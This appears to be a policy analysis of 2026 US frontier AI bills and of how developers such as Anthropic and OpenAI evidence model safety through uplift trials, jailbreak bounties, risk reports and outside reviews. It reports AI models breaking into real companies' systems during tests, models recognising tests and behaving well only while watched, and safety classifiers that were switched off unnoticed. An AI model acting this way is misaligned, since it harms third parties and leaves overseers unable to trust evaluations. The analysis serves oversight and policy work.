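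*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has since told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. This timetable is much faster than that of Illinois, where yearly audits start in 2028, or the FRONTIER Act. However, an auditor hired at the end of December has little time to settle what it should examine and by what standard.

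The present scheme is flexible, and a company facing the Commerce Department's export powers may feel pressured to take part in it even though it is nominally voluntary. But if ARI is right that the criteria are unspecified, a developer cannot know in advance what it has to show. Legislation would therefore restrain officials as well as developers. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to state their reasons, meet deadlines and notify Congress.

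The Act would also make its emergency procedure the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If officials used an export law for that purpose, their order would be unenforceable. Oddly, an official who cited a lesser danger could still use any other law that applied, because the restriction covers only imminent catastrophic risk.

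Lieu and fellow representative Nathaniel Moran proposed a simpler bill in July. It would require developers to be able to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A shutdown order would help only after someone noticed the emergency, so this power would complement testing but not replace it.

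### The Senate talks of September 2026

In September, senators discussed a duty of care for AI developers. Stan reported that their draft would also have created a power to block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. The commerce secretary could have asked a developer to prove it had met the duty.

The Senate plan would have reversed the usual burden of proof by requiring a company to show that it was careful, possibly before any accident. In a negligence case, an injured person has to prove carelessness, usually after an accident. The plan was stricter in this respect than California's SB 1047, under which the attorney general would have had to prove a violation. But unless the senators defined the required care more precisely, developers would have faced the same vagueness that critics disliked in SB 1047.

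On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill the following week. But by December, the main bills under discussion came from other members of Congress.

The override of state laws was an obvious obstacle. In a letter dated 16 September, the coalition urged senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal ones. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute. They also wanted the government to set binding standards, whereas a general duty of care would leave companies and courts to decide much of what it requires.

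Other senators proposed narrower or more drastic measures. Some sought a disclosure requirement that the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, would enforce (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). A separate bill to create an AI Safety Board failed to advance at the end of the month. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on artificial superintelligence and a cabinet-level department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). The ban would apply even if a developer had evidence that its system was safe.

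Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had already proposed in 2025 requiring the Department of Energy to test the most powerful models before developers could sell them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### Court orders in Anthropic's draft

The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would involve a court much earlier than the FRONTIER Act would. Private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each company and its frontier models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), companies could pay their own evaluators if the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department, which could seek a court order blocking the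 model.

Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act both allow 72 hours for reporting. In the FRONTIER Act, the period starts when the verifier decides that the model poses an imminent risk, whereas in Anthropic's draft it reportedly starts only when the evaluators complete their assessment. Evaluators who discovered a danger in the first week of a two-month assessment could therefore apparently wait another seven weeks before the 72 hours began under Anthropic's draft.

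Hashim called Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. His comparison with today is fair if the draft would take away powers that officials now use, since they would need a judge's agreement and evidence of an imminent danger. But the July FRONTIER Act also restricts those powers. The larger difference is that the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary stop a model first and defend the decision later, whereas under Anthropic's draft the model could stay available while the court considered the evidence.

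When Politico first reported on the draft, an Anthropic spokesperson told it that these were "sensible policies" the company had promoted since June, according to Bot Mutiny. Requiring a court order protects developers against a mistaken or politically motivated shutdown, a real concern when one official can close a product used by millions of people. Anthropic has particular reason to want this protection if, as Lieu's office reported, the government has already shut down two of its models under a law meant for exports. A short emergency order followed by a prompt court hearing might be a better compromise for a fast-moving danger. The FRONTIER Act provides for such an order but may delay the hearing by more than a month.

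### The three bills on the table in December 2026

The debate in Congress now centers on three proposals. Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. On 2 December, Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, according to Targeted News Service. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act the next day. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, as Hashim and colleagues explain.

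**The revised FRONTIER Act** is the least prescriptive of the three. It still relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte, who introduced the July version, has not joined the revised bill, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

**The MONITOR Act** would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. In a September essay, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had already called for a law placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

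The difference between an approval requirement and a power to block matters most when the regulator cannot keep up. Suppose companies want to release 20 models in a year and the regulator can properly review only ten. If every release needs approval, the other ten must wait, and companies would probably lobby for a larger regulator. If the government has only a power to block, the other ten are released without a proper review, and the public bears the risk.

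**The SAFE AI Act** would go furthest, by embedding government evaluators in companies to test models before they are released or used internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. In the announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, Maloy said developers should be able to show "they've done their homework".

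The draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. The Hugging Face attack seems a clear example, since OpenAI did not mean its models to break into another company. Depending on the final wording, Hugging Face might recover its losses without proving that OpenAI had been careless. Such liability could encourage developers to take precautions that no official had thought to require, although no company could pay the damages from a large enough catastrophe.

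### Limits on how fast capabilities grow

The SAFE draft also addresses recursive self-improvement. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) require companies to set limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what they put into development, and to keep to them. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could effectively ban fully automated AI research.

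Other proposals would only require monitoring. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides. The office's announcement also cites a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

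A limit on capability growth would be hard to apply because growth is hard to measure. If a new model's score rose from 40 to 60 on a test of hacking and from 90 to 92 on a test of biology, the overall increase would depend on how the two tests were weighted. A limit on inputs is easier to check but less reliable. If CAISI let a company double its training compute each year, and better methods tripled what each operation could achieve, the effective increase would be sixfold. Human oversight may be the most practical of the three to regulate, because an evaluator inside the company could see who approves experiments and how closely they read the results.

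Any limit would also put American companies at a disadvantage if foreign rivals ignored it, which is presumably why the employees asked for an international effort. CAISI could allow for this by setting loose limits at first, but Congress would have to give it enough staff and information to know when to tighten them.

Most of the SAFE draft's measures would take effect only 18 months after enactment, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. If the bill became law in March 2027, these measures would begin in September 2028. The emergency powers would begin almost immediately, so the government could halt a model long before it had agreed on standards for judging models. The delay is not unusual, as the July FRONTIER Act would have needed about as long to bring in its verifiers. Congress could shorten the wait by paying for government evaluators first and adopting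 provisional standards based on tests that companies already run.

None of the three is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then lapses. The sponsors can reintroduce them in the new Congress, which Democrats will control, but they would need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto.

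### Whether the SAFE draft would end open-weight release

One objection to the SAFE draft is that it would end open-weight release, in which anyone can download a model's weights. The developer might be liable for what downloaded copies do, even though it cannot recall them. Government standards might also require safeguards that anyone with a copy could remove.

Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. They would not bind an unrelated person who had already downloaded a model's weights and was running them alone, which makes an open model hard to recall. A regulator would therefore have good reason to be stricter before such a model is released, and the Act's definitions already list the release of weights among the changes that may require a new risk assessment.

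As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the draft requires models to meet safety standards and does not single out open release. A model that stayed harmless after someone removed its safeguards could presumably meet the standards and remain open. The liability rule covers *unintended* actions, so a developer might not be liable under it if a criminal told a downloaded model to attack a hospital, because the criminal, at least, would have intended the attack.

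This reply works for weaker models but not for the most capable ones. If a model is safe only because it refuses certain requests, testers could hardly approve the release of its weights. For such models, the objection is largely correct, and supporters have to argue that the restriction is justified. The draft could reduce the effect on other models by stating whether a developer is liable for copies that others have modified.

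### The dispute over state laws

Federal drafters also have to decide whether their rules should replace state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called Obernolte and Trahan's June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought its sweeping three-year override of state laws made it harmful overall.

The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the override to public disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the laws the override was aimed at. But the July text dropped the three-year limit, so the override would have lasted until Congress repealed it.

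The bill's wording left it somewhat unclear whether existing state laws would survive. It would have stopped states from adopting or enforcing rules that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers. California could have argued that SB 53's duties were not new, because they took effect before the federal act. The sponsors' summary makes clear that they meant the ban to cover such duties, and a court that consulted it would probably have ruled against California.

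Several kinds of state law would have survived. California could have continued its public nuisance claim against OpenAI, since the bill preserved general laws that do not target AI developers. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably have survived too, because they fall outside the three subjects the bill would have overridden. A state ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, like the one in SB 1047, might also have survived, because it does not require disclosure, an audit or a report. But the bill would have overridden any state requirement to obtain approval before release, so a state version of the MONITOR Act would have failed.

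The main argument for preemption is uniformity. Cosponsor Scott Peters praised the bill for offering uniform standards instead of separate rules in each state, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. This argument was not very strong in July, when the three state laws were nearly identical. It has become stronger since November, when California's government recommended that the state have its own standards, testers and shutdown power. If other large states did the same, a developer might have to satisfy several regulators that disagreed about the same model.

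Opponents reply that states should be able to act if Congress sets weak rules or fails to update them. California passed its law before Congress had passed one, and it can strengthen that law without waiting for national agreement. Jacobs called the SAFE proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", and the coalition that wrote to the Senate in September also wanted a strong federal minimum that states could exceed.

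Opponents of preemption have the advantage for now. CSIS had described the federal government as actively opposing state attempts to regulate frontier AI, but none of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. Congress could reduce duplication without preemption, for example by encouraging states to accept a federal incident report in place of their own. A developer that lost control of a model would then not have to prepare separate reports for the federal, California and New York governments.

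## How a developer shows that a model is safe enough

Most of the evidence about a model's safety will come from the company that built it, whether a private verifier, a court or the commerce secretary has the final say. The developer has to choose a threat scenario, decide how much capability would be too much, test the model with and without its safeguards, and judge how much risk remains. It then sets out its argument in writing, decides whether to release the model, and repeats the work when something changes. The most detailed public examples are two risk reports that Anthropic published in February and August 2026.

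### Choosing a scenario and a threshold

The main weapons scenario in Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* involves individuals or small groups with modest resources who use a model to obtain a known chemical or biological weapon. A separate scenario involves better-funded groups, possibly including experts, who create a new one. Anthropic left radiological and nuclear weapons out of the analysis because they depend more on access to materials than on knowledge. It prioritized biological weapons over chemical ones, reasoning that chemical attackers would need many smaller attacks to do comparable harm, which would give the authorities chances to catch them.

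This is a sensible way to decide where to look first, but it doesn't match the statutes, which list all four kinds of weapon. In the risk report, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and it deals with SB 53's definition in separate compliance documents. A regulator who read only the risk report would learn little about half the kinds of weapon on California's list.

The next element is the capability threshold. Anthropic uses two, CB-1 and CB-2 (for chemical and biological). A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could replace the rare experts whom a group would need to develop a new one. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has two levels, with different duties attached. OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks, and a model with "Critical"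 capability needs such safeguards even during development. An internal group recommends safeguards to the company's leaders, whom a board committee oversees. The leaders accept or reject the recommendation, so the people who decide whether the evidence is good enough also run the business.

Companies can change these thresholds. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to cover a model that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, but by August 2026 it covered only a model that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic acknowledged its models might give such attackers significant uplift but judged that they did not meet the new threshold. The same evidence might have required a different conclusion under the old wording.

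In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz called the substitution of experts a reasonable main scenario but worried about looking only at that route. He also thought companies should honour a threshold even when they have come to believe that crossing it is harmless, because a commitment is meant to settle the response in advance. He did not think Anthropic or OpenAI had so far made bad release decisions as a result.

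### Stronger safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model needed these protections, though it had not shown that the model was dangerous.

Part of the evidence was a controlled trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group could use the internet but not Anthropic's models, while the test group had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

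The control group scored 25 percent on average, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63 percent, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had set its threshold for ASL-3 at 2.8 times, equivalent to a score of 70, so the model fell short. But Anthropic reported the score as 63 plus or minus 13. If that is a margin of error, the true score could be anywhere from 50 to 76, or 2 to about 3 times the control score. That range includes the threshold, even without accounting for uncertainty in the control group's score. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42 plus or minus 11, and even the top of its range is only about 2.1 times the control score. Anthropic released that model under lighter protections.

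All the participants' plans had critical failures, even those that scored well, so the result did not show that Opus 4 would have made an attack succeed.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as "High" capability and added the safeguards for that level.

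Both companies put the burden of proof on the claim of safety. This is the cautious choice when a mistake could kill thousands of people, but filters that block dangerous biology also block some students and medical researchers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked on that model by about 85 percent, while still barring sensitive fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic evidently thought most of the requests it had been blocking were harmless.

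### What trials with people have found

The largest public trial in a real laboratory found no significant benefit from using a model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks chosen to represent the process of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without their safety filters, and the people judging the results did not know which participants had used a model.

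*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) instead tested novices on biology problems that people solve at a computer. The table compares the results of both studies with those of Anthropic's planning trial.

| Study | Task | Without a model | With a model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Drafting a plan in two days | Average score 25% | Average score 63% | 2.53 times the score |
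| *LLM Novice Uplift* | Biology problems at a computer | About 5% correct | Over 17% correct | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | Completing the core laboratory tasks | 5 of 76 people (6.6%) | 4 of 77 people (5.2%) | 0.79 times the success rate (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Hong and colleagues | Growing cells, one of those tasks | 55.3% succeeded | 68.8% succeeded | 1.25 times the success rate (not statistically significant) |

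Models helped novices much more with writing and on-screen problem-solving than with hands-on work. In the laboratory trial, the models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for routine procedures but often recommended the wrong materials when a task required choosing specific ones. Participants with and without models both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, those with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

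The laboratory result is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears. So few people finished the core tasks that the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so a model might have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5 to 10 percent with the usual statistical test, a trial would need about 430 people in each group. Hong and colleagues had fewer than a fifth of that number in each group.

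The researchers also found signs of a modest benefit. After the trial, they combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that using a model multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with a model got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. With eight months instead of eight weeks, someone might have used that advantage to finish the work.

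A state enforcing SB 53 would probably cite the computer tests, because they bear on whether a model gives "expert-level assistance". Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48 percent on another test, made up of virology questions with images, while human experts scored 22 percent. A developer defending itself under the first version of SB 1047 would prefer the laboratory trial, because that bill's standard was how much harder the harm would be to cause without the model.

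All of this evidence about people concerns models from 2025. Anthropic automatically applies ASL-3 to any model at least as capable as Opus 4, and reserves its expensive uplift trials for models below the frontier, where it needs to know whether lighter protections are enough. This saves money and errs on the side of caution about safeguards, but it also means the February report relied partly on trial results from Opus 4 to describe the risk from Opus 4.6.

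The company has based its more recent judgements mainly on other kinds of test. In September 2026, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, that the model had CB-1 capabilities but fell short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, it reached the same conclusion in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2.

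### What a clean test result proves

Trials with people are rare, so developers rely heavily on counting how often testers can get dangerous help from a model with safeguards. Ideally testers never succeed, and there is a simple rule for interpreting a count of zero.

If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is the highest p that still gives n failures a 5 percent chance. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 3,000 attempts without a success in the earlier example therefore give an upper bound of 1 in 1,000. Testers would need 3 million such attempts to lower the bound to 1 in a million.

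The rule assumes that the attempts are independent. If testers try 50 small variations on each of 60 methods, they have made 3,000 attempts. But if each method works in either all of its variations or none, they have run only 60 independent tests, and the upper bound is 5 percent.

The rule also fails when attackers find and share methods that the testers missed. A trick might succeed nine times out of ten, but be used in only 1 in 10,000 of the testers' attempts. The testers would then have about a three in four chance of making 3,000 attempts without seeing it succeed. Once one attacker found it and posted it online, everyone who copied it would succeed 90 percent of the time. Some people do try to misuse models. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes misuse, including biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

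Finally, a developer's report of zero incidents is only as reliable as its search for them. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan had missed a batch of records containing a fourth. The company noticed the batch only while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It then searched about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

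### Testing the safeguards

Because Anthropic thinks its best models could help a beginner make a known weapon, its case for releasing them depends on safeguards. The most important are classifiers, separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous answers. Anthropic pays outside hackers up to $45,000 to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the classifiers on nearly any question. More than 100 hackers a month have taken part on average since May 2025. The test is more realistic than thousands of fixed attempts because hackers can adapt their methods. However, it covers only eight harmful questions.

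Some users are exempt from the classifiers. In February 2026, one large life sciences company was allowed up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users also had them. People using a version of Claude on the US government's classified networks were exempt too. Anthropic vets the companies, and the government vets its own staff. Anthropic took all this into account when it rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible".

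Anthropic later corrected that February rating from very low to low. According to The Next Web, the classifiers had not been running on the platforms where contractors chat with models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had produced some 133 million exchanges there over eleven months, and the setting that turned off the blocking had also turned off the logs that would have revealed the problem. Many of the vendors that employed the contractors could not have screened out a person with dangerous intentions.

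The company then used Claude to search the exchanges, and Claude flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from contractors whose job was to look for dangerous answers. Anthropic's staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the contractors' conversations, and found no clear misuse.

By the 3/n rule, finding no misuse in a sample of 30 is still consistent with a rate of about 10 percent, so dozens of the 378 conversations could have been misuse disguised as testing. Anthropic itself thought that a malicious person could have got a testing job at a vendor, and these conversations would have been an obvious place for that person to hide misuse. Reading all 378 would have taken a few days and settled the question for the conversations that Claude had flagged.

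### Tests that miss what a model can do

Testers may fail to draw out an ability that a model has because they prompt it poorly, give up early or lack tools that an attacker would add. Anthropic reduces this problem on some automated tasks by giving the model five attempts. A model that succeeds 30 percent of the time on one attempt has an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five. Anthropic also tests versions of its models that have not learned to refuse. Even so, testers cannot rule out that a better method would draw out more.

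Other tests have become too easy. Writing about an unreleased model it called Model 2, Anthropic said in August 2026 that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This made the company less confident in its assessment than in earlier ones. If an old model and a new one both score 95 out of 100, the test is little help in judging how much more dangerous the new one is.

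A harder problem is that a model may be able to tell that it is being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes. Mowshowitz points out that it matters most in the case testers worry about, because a model with dangerous aims would have the strongest reason to behave well while watched.

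For example, suppose 1 percent of models are dangerous because they have such aims, and 99 percent of harmless models pass a test of good behaviour. If only 10 percent of the dangerous models pass, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent. If 95 percent pass because they recognise the test, a pass lowers the chance only to 0.96 percent, so the developer learns almost nothing.

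A model can also mistake real systems for part of a test. In Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents, the testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty setup connected it to the internet. A model that makes this mistake may do damage that it would otherwise avoid.

Even an accurate test describes only the model as tested, and someone may later retrain it or connect it to new tools. If the developer releases the weights, the evidence about safeguards loses most of its value, because classifiers, user vetting and rapid responses to new jailbreaks all depend on the company running the model, and other people can often undo its refusal training. The developer would then have to show that the model couldn't help much even without safeguards. Anthropic no longer makes that claim about its best models. Theft creates the same problem. Anthropic thinks its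 security would stop most thieves, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed attackers from that claim.

### Safety cases

A developer has to combine all this into an argument. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each step. In September 2026, two months after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

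In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described more specific practices, including a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. It also reports that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. An inspector could check these claims.

Anthropic's August report sets out a formal argument as well as listing its precautions. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains the part about misalignment, roughly a model acting in ways its developer would reject. Anthropic divides the risk into several types and treats each as the product of three numbers: how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would cause, and what share of that harm the safeguards would miss. It then argues that most of these numbers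 are low. Many of those arguments depend on the claim that current models are unlikely to be able to undermine their overseers in secret. If that is true, the lack of evidence of a serious problem is a good sign.

When several parts of a risk estimate rely on the same claim, the total is very sensitive to doubt about that claim. For instance, a developer that assumes models can't hide what they are doing might put the chance of hidden misalignment at 1 percent and expect its safeguards to miss 10 percent of the harm, which leaves 0.1 percent of the possible harm. If models can hide what they are doing, those figures might be 10 percent and 90 percent, which leaves 9 percent. A developer that is 95 percent sure of its assumption should use the weighted average of the two results, about 0.55 percent. That is more than five times the original estimate, and most of it comes from the 5 percent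 chance that the assumption is wrong.

Anthropic seems to have reasoned in a similar way. According to The Next Web, the company thought its arguments probably still supported a "very low" rating for misalignment, but it raised the rating to "low" because recent incidents had made it less certain.

### METR's reviews

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk of catastrophe was probably low. They thought so mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought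 its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

The reason for their agreement matters as much as the agreement, because an argument that a model is too weak to cause a disaster no longer holds when the model improves, whereas an argument that good safeguards would prevent one might also apply to the next model. Anthropic therefore needs new evidence before it can safely apply this conclusion to later models.

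Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they judged the argument without testing the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, although it made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR had much more access for its next review, which covered the risk from AI that automates research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by then. Anthropic's February report had rated this risk very low, and METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that rating.

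In all three reviews, outside experts found problems with the company's evidence or with its account of where its models stood, even when they agreed with its view of the risk. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise its risk assessments, but not to show that an outsider finds them persuasive.

### Release and reassessment

Once the argument is written, the company can do more than simply release the model or withhold it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) announced one model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations doing medical research or defending computer networks can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. Each form needs its own argument because the evidence for Fable is mostly about classifiers, while the evidence for Mythos is mostly about who the users are.

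A threshold can also slow development. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might meet the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. According to Axios, OpenAI slowed the release because it could not rule this out. The threshold led to a delay and extra safeguards, but OpenAI eventually released Astra with a "Critical" rating.

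Deadlines could undermine this kind of caution. Khan notes that OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law would require the government to evaluate a model before release, but would let the developer release it anyway if the evaluators did not finish in time. A developer might therefore benefit from supplying its evidence late.

The developer has to repeat this work when the model or its safeguards change. Before loosening Fable 5's biology filter, Anthropic asked inside and outside experts to comment on the new rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that it would still "generally trigger" for harmful requests and for sensitive research, according to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. That is the right kind of check, but "generally" is vague, and a verifier would want to know what share of dangerous requests the old filter caught and what share the new one catches.

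### Whether the evidence would meet the legal standards

No enacted frontier AI law requires a developer to meet a standard of reasonable assurance or reasonable care before release, but the published evidence is now good enough to consider how well a developer would meet either standard.

Anthropic could make a strong case that it took reasonable care in testing for biological misuse. It ran controlled trials, hired outside graders, paid hackers to attack its safeguards and added protections before it had proof of danger. Its case would be weaker on how it operated its safeguards. A court might well think that a careful company would have checked that its filters were running on all its traffic, since the check would have taken little effort and the possible harm was enormous. Anthropic's later disclosure and correction would count in its favour, but they would not show that it was careful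 during the eleven-month gap.

Anthropic cannot give reasonable assurance that its best models lack dangerous capabilities, because it judges that they have CB-1 capabilities. It could only offer assurance about the risk that remains after safeguards. It might be able to do so, even in the demanding sense that auditors use, for an older model such as Sonnet 4, whose trial score was well below the threshold. For the newest models, the evidence about people is out of date, and the rest depends on safeguards that have already failed once, and nobody noticed for months.

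The evidence on misalignment falls further short of the auditors' standard. An auditor who thinks a company's accounts are probably right but can't get enough evidence to be confident must withhold a clean opinion. METR's October review describes much the same position. Anthropic might still satisfy the looser meaning in securities law, because a prudent official can act on a best guess when better evidence isn't available. A legislature that wanted the stricter meaning would have to say so and accept that no developer could currently meet it for its most capable models.

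Better trials would help developers assess the risk of biological misuse, but they are slow. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026, after Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. A trial large enough to detect a doubling of the success rate would need more than five times as many people. Unless developers delay releases until such trials finish, the best evidence about what a model lets people do will usually come from trials of its predecessors.

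## Arguments for and against these rules

Careful testing takes time and money, and afterward the developer of a leading model may still be unsure how dangerous it is. Since California's SB 1047, people have disagreed about whether the law should require such testing anyway. Both sides relied heavily on predictions in 2024, and events have since tested some of them.

### Supporters and opponents of SB 1047

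The bill divided Democrats and AI researchers. California's Senate passed an early version by 32 votes to 1, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024). But in August, eight California Democrats in Congress urged Newsom to veto it. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed", Fortune (2024) reported.

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award for work behind modern AI, supported the bill. In a letter with two other professors, they stressed that it demanded little, since it created no licensing regime. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill, and the state council of the service workers' union SEIU backed it. Elon Musk also supported it, although his company xAI would probably have had to comply.

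Fei-Fei Li, who later helped lead Newsom's expert group, argued in an essay for Fortune (2024) that the bill would hurt universities, the public sector and "little tech", which were already at a disadvantage to the technology giants. Bengio (2024) replied in the same magazine that the bill was a measured first step. Other critics included Andrew Ng, Meta's chief scientist Yann LeCun, the venture capital firm a16z and the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, according to a July article in Fortune (2024). Meta warned that the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development, and Google also wrote to Wiener with concerns, according to ThePrint.

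Some of the argument was about motives. Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, dismissed a list of the bill's backers as "EA just doing EA things", a reference to effective altruism, a movement whose donors fund much of the research on AI catastrophe. Supporters could point out that Li had her own start-up, which Fortune (2024) said had raised $230 million. Neither point is a strong argument for or against the bill. The bill would have applied to Li's company only if it spent more than two-fifths of that money on a single training run.

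Like Anthropic, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took a middle position. In June it registered as supporting the bill if legislators amended it.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill but agreed with its supporters on several points. In his message to the state Senate, he wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve and with those who thought the state had no role in matters of national security. He also wrote that a law for California alone "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

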